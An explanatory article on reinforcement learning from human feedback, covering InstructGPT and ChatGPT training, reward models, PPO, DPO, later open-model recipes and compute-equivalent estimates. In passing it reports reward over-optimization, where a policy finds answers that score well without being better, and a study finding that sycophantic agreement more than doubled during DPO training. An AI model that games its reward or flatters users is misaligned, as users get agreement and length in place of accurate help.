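# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the improvement of chatbots in 2022 and 2023

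## From text predictors to chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts people's preferences and scores answers accordingly, then train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI applied the method to InstructGPT in January 2022 and to ChatGPT that November, and other large developers followed in 2023. Many accounts credit RLHF with the jump in usefulness that the public noticed when ChatGPT came out, but its share of the credit is hard to determine because it reached the public together with stronger underlying models, example answers written by people, and a free website with a chat box.

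### What a base model does with a question

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, adjusts the model until it predicts well across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It writes by picking a likely next word or fragment, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

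GPT-3 was the base model that made this approach famous. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it without further training for particular tasks. They described each task in ordinary text, sometimes with worked examples, and let the model continue. The examples helped considerably, though they did not change the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several.

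Plain requests often worked less well. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a user who asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might well respond with similar phrases, as though continuing a list. This is a sensible prediction, since such a line on the web may well come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, but it doesn't give the user an explanation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task" that the user has in mind.

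The problem is often how a base model responds more than what it knows. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted a much later base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of years in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences.

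### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Everything that happens to a model after pretraining goes by the name of post-training. The recipe that OpenAI settled on in 2022 had three stages in all:

1. Pretraining produces a base model by next-word prediction.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers, often written by people, which the model learns to imitate.
3. RLHF lets the model write answers of its own and makes the ones that people would prefer more likely.

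OpenAI had released an early version of InstructGPT to customers by January 2021, and on 27 January 2022 it made the InstructGPT models the default for businesses that paid to use GPT-3. In the accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the three stages in detail. They reported that human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

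The models OpenAI sold differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company said that they came from "a similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later. It did so in an index of its models for researchers, which it has since taken down. An answer on a Microsoft support forum, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, preserves part of the index. OpenAI had pretrained a new generation, GPT-3.5, on text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. It used the base model of that generation, code-davinci-002, to make text-davinci-002, which came out in the first half of 2022. It then improved that model into text-davinci-003, released on 28 November.

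OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differently. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that people had written and model-written answers that people had rated highly. Only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning against a learned score, using an algorithm called PPO. For months before this difference became public, outside researchers had attributed text-davinci-002's quirks to RLHF.

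OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after text-davinci-003. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and wrote that it had trained it with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from some differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI recast the InstructGPT data as dialogue, mixed it with the new dialogues and used the mixture for SFT. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO, and it carried out several rounds of the whole process.

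According to the same announcement, ChatGPT was built from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. In November, the public therefore got a much better base model than the 2020 one, a new round of post-training, and a free chat window all at once. Most people who tried ChatGPT had never used GPT-3, let alone text-davinci-002, so the improvement they saw reflected more than two years of work.

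GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic, which had published a good deal of research on RLHF in 2022, released its assistant Claude. Neither company released its base models. In July 2023, Meta published the Llama 2 base models alongside chat versions trained with SFT and RLHF, so anyone with the hardware could compare them. This is no longer possible with OpenAI's older models, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the original GPT-3 on 4 January 2024. What outsiders know about how these models changed from one to the next comes largely from tests run before that date.

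### Two senses of "RLHF"

Writers use "RLHF" in a narrow and a wide sense, and how much credit it deserves depends heavily on which one they mean. In the narrow sense, RLHF is only the reinforcement learning stage, along with the human comparisons and learned score it needs. In the wide sense, it also includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and sometimes all of post-training.

OpenAI encouraged the wide sense of RLHF. Its January 2022 post described RLHF as a technique in which labelers "provide demonstrations of the desired model behavior" and rank outputs, though the demonstrations are used in the SFT stage. When it announced GPT-4, OpenAI again used "RLHF" for all the fine-tuning that turned the base model into an assistant. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 RLHF "encompassed much of the interest" in post-training, and now treats it as one component among several. A newer component is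 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one.

The large improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is all due to RLHF in the wide sense. RLHF in the narrow sense accounts only for what remains after subtracting the effect of SFT, and a strict comparison would also subtract what a well-written prompt could have achieved with GPT-3 without any training. Ouyang and colleagues tested plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt full of examples, the SFT model and the final model separately, and found a gain at each step. Much other evidence is less detailed. For example, Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, while most of the pretraining stayed the same. This is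 a large gain from post-training, but it is unclear how much of it came from learning on preferences. From here on, "RLHF" has the narrow sense unless otherwise stated.

### Three kinds of gain

"Capability", like "RLHF", has several meanings. When people say that training made a model more capable, they may mean that it can now do something the base model could not do under any prompt, in any number of attempts. They may mean that it now reliably does on a plain request what the base model could do only sometimes or with careful prompting. Researchers call this elicitation. Or they may mean that people prefer its answers, perhaps because they are fuller, clearer or kinder, whether or not they are more often right.

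A small test that Scale AI ran in late 2022 shows the difference between improving a model's abilities and eliciting them. The company had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had a stake in the result. It had that model and the older text-davinci-002 sort 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops into positive, negative and neutral. With four labeled examples in the prompt, the older model was slightly ahead, at 91.6% against 87.2%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as the older model had been with them. The improvement was a very pure case of elicitation, because the newer model no longer needed to be shown the task but was no better at judging reviews.

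In the same test, text-davinci-003 used 42 words on average when asked for a one-sentence summary, and text-davinci-002 used 23. Scale AI thought the extra material was usually helpful but also found the summaries wordy, so whether this counts as an improvement depends on the reader. Text-davinci-003 could also write a rhyming poem on request, which text-davinci-002 mostly could not. The test does not establish that this was a new ability, though it looks like one, because Scale AI compared only the two fine-tuned models. One would also have to show that the base model could not rhyme, even with good examples and many tries. Claims of new abilities very often fail on this point, because a failure under one prompt is weak evidence of an inability.

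In 2022, OpenAI favored the elicitation view. It wrote that its procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had trouble getting out of it by prompting, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. Yao Fu's *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023) makes the same case for the whole GPT-3.5 family, noting that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on about 77,000 examples. The argument is reasonable but falls short of proof. A small dataset can hardly add a large store of facts, but it might still teach a model to combine skills that it had never combined before. Lambert, who has defended the elicitation view himself, now expects it to hold mainly for models with light post-training, a group that certainly includes InstructGPT, and to fail for the newest models, on which developers spend far more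 computing power after pretraining.

Lambert objects to the tendency to dismiss the last kind of gain, answers that people like better, as mere style, and for everyday use he has a point. He contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. The other recognizes the stress and suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Neither reply contains knowledge that the other lacks, yet most people would find the second more useful. But training on preferences also teaches a model whatever people prefer for poor reasons. For example, a longer or more confident answer can win a comparison without being more accurate.

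People still disagree about how much RLHF in the narrow sense added to the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, in which of the three kinds of gain, and whether such gains run out. OpenAI had already hinted at a limit when it announced ChatGPT. It attributed the chatbot's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers and partly to "well-known over-optimization issues", in which enough training against a learned score keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped getting better.

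## How human comparisons are turned into training

The learned score that OpenAI partly blamed for ChatGPT's long-windedness is learned from tens of thousands of rankings by hired contractors. Ouyang and colleagues used such rankings to train InstructGPT, with a procedure that Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, calls the "intellectual template" for much of what developers have done since.

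### The contractors and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to write the example answers for SFT and rank the models' answers. It chose people who did well on a test of how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, and how well they answered delicate requests. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

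Most of the requests, or prompts, came from customers who typed them into a web page for trying out earlier InstructGPT models. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. It also had the contractors write their own prompts, because at first few customers sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

| Stage | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
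|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The reinforcement learning stage needs no new human labels, because the reward model can score any answer to any prompt. All the prompts for this stage (PPO) came from customers, compared with 80% of those for the reward model and only 11% of those for SFT. OpenAI compared the finished models mainly on customers' prompts, so some of RLHF's advantage over SFT may come from training on more realistic requests rather than from the human comparisons.

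### From rankings to scores

A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and then ranked them, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. People find it easier to agree on which of two answers is better than on whether an answer deserves a 5 or a 6. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

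The reward model was a language model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI replaced its last layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and the number it outputs is the answer's score, or reward, written r below.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. Under it, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

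P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose answer A scores one point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between two scores when raters choose the higher-scoring answer and narrows it when they don't. If 73% of raters would choose A, the average loss is lowest when A scores 1 point higher than B. The size of the gap therefore reflects how large a majority prefers the higher-scoring answer.

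The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale of quality. If half the raters love jokes and half hate them, the reward model can only learn an average. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

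When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs of answers together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same update solved this. OpenAI also used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted choices better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computing power to run.

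The scores also depend on what OpenAI told its contractors to value. When they were producing training data, it asked them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result.

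### What the reinforcement learning stage maximizes

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy, which is the language model itself, to write whatever scores highest. Taken literally this would lead to overoptimization, since the reward model is only reliable for answers that resemble the ones people compared, and a policy trained hard enough will find odd answers with undeserved high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the SFT model:

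objective = expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. If no probabilities have changed, it is zero. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the penalty discourages change. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty also preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

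This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, take the starting probability of every possible answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. A toy case with only three possible answers and β = 1 shows the effect:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
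| B | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02 at a KL divergence of 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The objective is therefore 1.02 − 0.34 = 0.68, compared with 0.4 for the unchanged model. Always giving answer C would earn the full reward of 2, but the divergence would be 2.30 nats and the objective −0.30. Setting β to 0.5 halves the penalty on divergence, and the best policy then gives C 71% of the time, with an average reward of 1.62 and a divergence of 1.21 nats. The gain in reward is about twice what it was with β = 1, and the divergence is more than three times as large.

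The solution gives only limited support to the view that RLHF only elicits abilities the starting model already has. It reweights the starting model's answers, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, and the multiplier can be enormous. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, which means one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by exp(50), or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. The exact solution would then put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, however unlikely they were at first. In practice, the way training finds good answers sets a much tighter limit on which answers can become likely.

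### How PPO approaches the solution

Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because the total in the last step runs over every possible answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works toward it by trial and error. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, describe a setup with four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a "critic" that predicts how much reward to expect. One round goes as follows:

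1. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, 512 in the case of InstructGPT.
2. The reward model scores each answer. The program then subtracts β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer is under the policy than under the starting model.
3. The program compares this net reward with the critic's prediction. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

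In the toy case, the average reward at the start is 0.4 and the penalty is zero, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.4, +0.6 and +1.6. The first updates therefore favor C strongly and B mildly. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows and its net reward shrinks, while A becomes rarer and gets a bonus. At the exact solution, all three answers have the same net reward, 0.68, so their advantages are zero and the policy stops changing.

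"Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of each step. The scores in a batch are noisy, and they apply to answers the policy generated before it was updated. PPO therefore gives no further credit once an answer's probability has moved by a set fraction, which was 20% for InstructGPT. If C's probability started the round at 0.10, raising it beyond 0.12 would bring no extra credit until the policy had generated a new batch.

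OpenAI ran this loop for 256,000 answers, in 500 batches, with about eight answers per prompt. An answer that the starting model would give once in a million attempts would probably never have come up, so the reward model would never have scored it. Elicitation therefore describes InstructGPT's training better than the formula alone would suggest. The description is incomplete, because training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and a policy can move in small steps from answers it gives often to answers it used to give very rarely.

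The training loop also made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. To reduce this loss, OpenAI also trained the policy to predict eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data for every answer in the reinforcement learning stage, with a weight of 27.8 on that part of the update. It called this variant PPO-ptx, and the paper uses the name InstructGPT for models trained this way. The added training recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed human ratings.

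OpenAI also tried the seemingly simpler remedy of raising β to keep the policy closer to where it started. On its smallest model, it tested values up to 2, a hundred times the usual setting, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference. Rewards fell sharply, and scores on two reading tests still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty only compares the models on answers to customers' prompts, which cover a much narrower range of material than pretraining text, so it does little to preserve their other abilities.

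A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because it learned from comparisons between earlier policies' answers, and the new answers look less and less like those. Thousands of comparisons between muddled and passable answers don't prepare it well to choose between two good ones. OpenAI therefore designed the procedure as a cycle in which contractors compare answers from the current best policy, and their comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. For InstructGPT, most comparisons still involved answers from SFT models, with some from PPO models.

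### What comparisons can teach that demonstrations cannot

Training on comparisons takes much more work than imitation, but it is useful partly because people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have written. Lambert illustrates this with two robotics clips of attempted backflips. Almost anyone can pick the better one, but few people could do a backflip, and it is hard to write down a formula for a good one. The same is true of poems, proofs and explanations for children. Rafailov and colleagues add that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. When raters choose the best of several answers, they can train the model toward better answers than any of them would have written alone, as long as they can still tell which answer is better.

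Another problem with imitation is that an SFT model learns to match the whole range of its examples, including the mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Likewise, a coding assistant should write like the rare excellent programmer in its training data rather than the average one. Training toward a reward can teach the model to favor the best part of the range.

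Any departure from the example can also raise the SFT loss, whether or not it matters, so a harmless synonym can raise it as much as a wrong date. Closeness to the contractors' exact words was evidently a poor measure of quality in OpenAI's SFT models. After one pass through the data, the models became worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but OpenAI trained them for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

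Training on comparisons also corrects the model's own mistakes. During SFT the model always continues from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own. If it makes a false claim in the first sentence, no demonstration has shown it what to do next, and it may produce more text supporting the claim. Demonstrations only give the model examples to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy writes the whole answer, including any errors, and the score makes that answer less likely if people would dislike it.

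Despite these advantages, each comparison carries little information. Choosing between two answers conveys at most one bit, whereas a written demonstration specifies every word. A base model that mostly continues questions with more questions would also give raters few answers worth choosing. It therefore makes sense to begin with SFT, which quickly makes reasonable answers common, and then use comparisons to teach finer distinctions.

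### Direct preference optimization

PPO is expensive and temperamental, with several large models in play and an answer to generate at every step. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), runs the exact solution backward. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards also follow from the best policy:

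r(answer) = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant contains the total that nobody can compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In the toy case, answer C rose from 0.10 to 0.37 and A fell from 0.70 to 0.35. The logarithms of the new-to-old ratios are 1.32 for C and −0.68 for A. They differ by 2, which is also the difference between the rewards of C and A.

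DPO replaces the reward in the reward model's loss with this expression and adjusts the language model directly. Before training, every ratio is 1, so every pair has a predicted preference of 50% and a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model's implied rewards rank the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting was important, because a version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

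In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue. Those models were small even then, and later results are more mixed. Hou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ivison and colleagues that found significant advantages for PPO. Lambert, who has used DPO for many open models, estimates that DPO gives about 80% or more of the final performance for far less effort and money.

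Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models, and does not train on new answers the model generates, so it cannot correct mistakes that first appear during training. DPO is not RLHF in the narrow sense, because it involves no reinforcement learning, but it learns from the same kind of data and aims at the same optimum.

The contrast within each pair can still teach a model more than the better answer alone, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), *Olmo 3*, provides fairly direct evidence of this. The Allen Institute for AI built part of the DPO data for its open model Olmo 3 by pairing answers from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, with answers from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training Olmo further to imitate the strong model's answers made it worse, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with weak ones improved it. Comparisons can also teach unintended behavior.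 *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user for its own sake, more than doubled during the DPO stage.

### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, DPO dominated open models in 2024, and from 2025 developers shifted more and more of their computing power to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference learning remains one of several training stages, but its place varies. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts RLHF after the stages for verifiable tasks and software engineering, to improve instruction following and general conversation quality. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running the two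 kinds of reinforcement learning together, where each answer goes to an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on the task.

Human raters have become much less prominent. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss project that used other language models as judges to train models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the larger model, the team collected answers to about 246,000 prompts from a pool of 24 models of very different sizes. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. The team then switched to online DPO, in which the model being trained writes several new answers to each prompt and the judge picks the best and worst. This lets the model learn from its own mistakes, which ordinary DPO does not. The team trained the smaller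 model with online DPO alone, but in the larger model that produced short, brittle answers.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's open recipe, keeps reinforcement learning for this stage but still uses no new human labels. It trains a public base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages, with RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a mathematical check. An existing open reward model scores the answers. The recipe replaces PPO with a variant called GRPO, which needs no critic because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The team chose GRPO over DPO so that the model would learn from its own current answers. An unfiltered set of conversation prompts noticeably hurt coding and instruction following, and a more varied set hurt scientific reasoning, apparently because the reward model could not score such answers reliably.

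Training on preferences produced different results in the two projects. For Apertus, the average score on the team's development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one, with gains in mathematics and knowledge as well as chat. For Rufus-Air, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by an AI, rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, while scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since the Apertus set included mathematics, code and reasoning, while the final Rufus-Air set consisted of conversation. Rufus-Air had also been through seven earlier stages, six of them reinforcement learning on particular skills, which left less for the last stage to improve.

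## The gain in human ratings, and its equivalent in training compute

InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3, which had no post-training, so human feedback had far more to improve than it does in the models of 2026. OpenAI measured the improvement mainly by asking contractors which models' answers they preferred. The best-known claim about the size of the gain, that RLHF was worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size, is based on these ratings. The ratings support the claim, but largely because making GPT-3 bigger raised its ratings so little.

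### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues set aside 3,196 test prompts, an average of fewer than two per customer, from customers whose prompts they had not used in training. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and counted how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They used that model as the baseline because it ranked near the middle.

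The comparison included GPT-3 both with and without a prompt of added examples. To find the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for examples that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions when placed before a customer's request. They kept the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. Raters scored plain GPT-3 lowest, then prompted GPT-3, then the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO highest. The table gives results for the largest InstructGPT model.

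| Opponent, with 175 billion parameters | Comparisons won by InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| Prompted GPT-3 | 71% (± 4) |
| SFT model | 73.4% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and the resulting models performed slightly worse than its own SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and short questions. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The benefit of fine-tuning on instructions therefore depended heavily on the choice of tasks.

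The SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3, yet InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, so the two results may not conflict, but the figures are too rough to show exactly how much each stage added. A win rate also doesn't measure how strongly raters preferred an answer, so a model whose answers were only slightly better every time could win every comparison.

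Many of GPT-3's losses were probably not close, though. When OpenAI asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began telling the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. OpenAI chose these prompts to illustrate its point, and noted that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time.

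Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the prompt. OpenAI checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. One was that the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, who wrote plain instructions. OpenAI repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

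The other concern was that InstructGPT might have learned the quirks of the roughly 40 people who trained it. OpenAI hired more raters from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of their judgments in training. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In a related test, OpenAI divided its original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence that InstructGPT did not simply learn individual quirks, but weaker evidence that it did not learn tastes most raters share, such as a liking for fuller answers. Also, none of the raters were the customers who had written the prompts.

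Contractors also answered specific questions about each response, which left less room for taste. On "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a given article, the response should contain nothing that isn't in the source. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these responses and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT was also better at keeping to explicit limits, such as two paragraphs. These useful gains go beyond tone, but the comparison is with GPT-3, so they include the effect of SFT. Closed-domain tasks were only about 12% of the test prompts.

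### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to its service for developers, and had each model answer every prompt once. Labelers judged which answer the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI had removed very short and very common prompts, along with any that contained disallowed content, so the remaining requests were somewhat more demanding than average.

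The 70.2% figure is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because it probably compares two models that both went through it. OpenAI did not specify which version of GPT-3.5 it used, but the one in ChatGPT had certainly gone through RLHF. GPT-4 also had a new base model, and OpenAI withheld its size, training compute, data and training method. Better pretraining, better demonstrations and more comparisons could each account for part of the result. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require raters to compare GPT-4's answers before and after that stage.

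The result still helps in judging the claim about size, because it suggests that better pretraining can lead raters to prefer a model once both models follow instructions. The small effect of size in the InstructGPT ratings may be specific to base models, which often fail to attempt the task at any size.

### How to express a gain in training compute

It is hard to say whether a win rate of 85% is a bigger achievement than, for example, ten more points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common currency. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

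1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model that used the same compute C but has the improvement.
3. Estimate how much compute, C′, a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with the improvement performs as well as one without it that used five times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the improvement did not raise performance.

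Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took published results for more than a dozen techniques and mostly calculated lower bounds. If a small model with the improvement beats a large one without it, the gain must be greater than the ratio of their training compute. This is easy to work out for GPT-3, because OpenAI trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so that compute is proportional to the number of parameters. For InstructGPT, they read the following ratios from the ratings:

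| Step | Added to | Improved ratings more than |
|---|---|---|
| A well-chosen prompt | Plain GPT-3 | A 130-fold increase in size |
| SFT | Prompted GPT-3 | A 30-fold increase in size |
| RLHF | The SFT model | A 130-fold increase in size |

Multiplying the last two numbers gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for instruction following, the highest that Davidson and colleagues reported for any technique in their main summary. They estimated a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks for teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and more than 9 for prompting a model to reason step by step.

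### How far to trust the figure of 3,900

The ratios are coarse because OpenAI had only three model sizes. The largest was 29 times the size of the middle one and 135 times the size of the smallest, which Davidson and colleagues rounded to 30 and 130, so "more than 130" is the highest bound the data could have produced. The table may overstate RLHF's advantage over SFT, since even a modest difference could move the result from one available model size to the next.

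The product of 3,900 also goes well beyond anything OpenAI tested. It implies that a prompted GPT-3 would need more than 5 trillion parameters to match the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion. This assumes that the ratio for SFT, which OpenAI measured on models of up to 175 billion parameters, would still hold for one about 30 times larger. By the same arithmetic, the prompt and the two stages of training together would be equivalent to multiplying plain GPT-3's compute by more than 500,000. A lower bound of 130 for the whole procedure is much safer, because it follows directly from the small InstructGPT model's win over the large prompted GPT-3.

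Davidson and colleagues called the metric "overly optimistic" because the reinforcement learning stage directly maximized raters' preference. Pretraining could raise these ratings only as a side effect, so the comparison favors reinforcement learning.

The weak effect of size causes an even bigger distortion. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds n points to a score. A technique that adds 20 points is then worth 10^(20/n) times the compute. That is 100 times if n is 10, 10,000 times if n is 5, and ten billion times if n is 2, although the technique adds the same 20 points in each case. As n approaches zero, the compute-equivalent gain goes to infinity.

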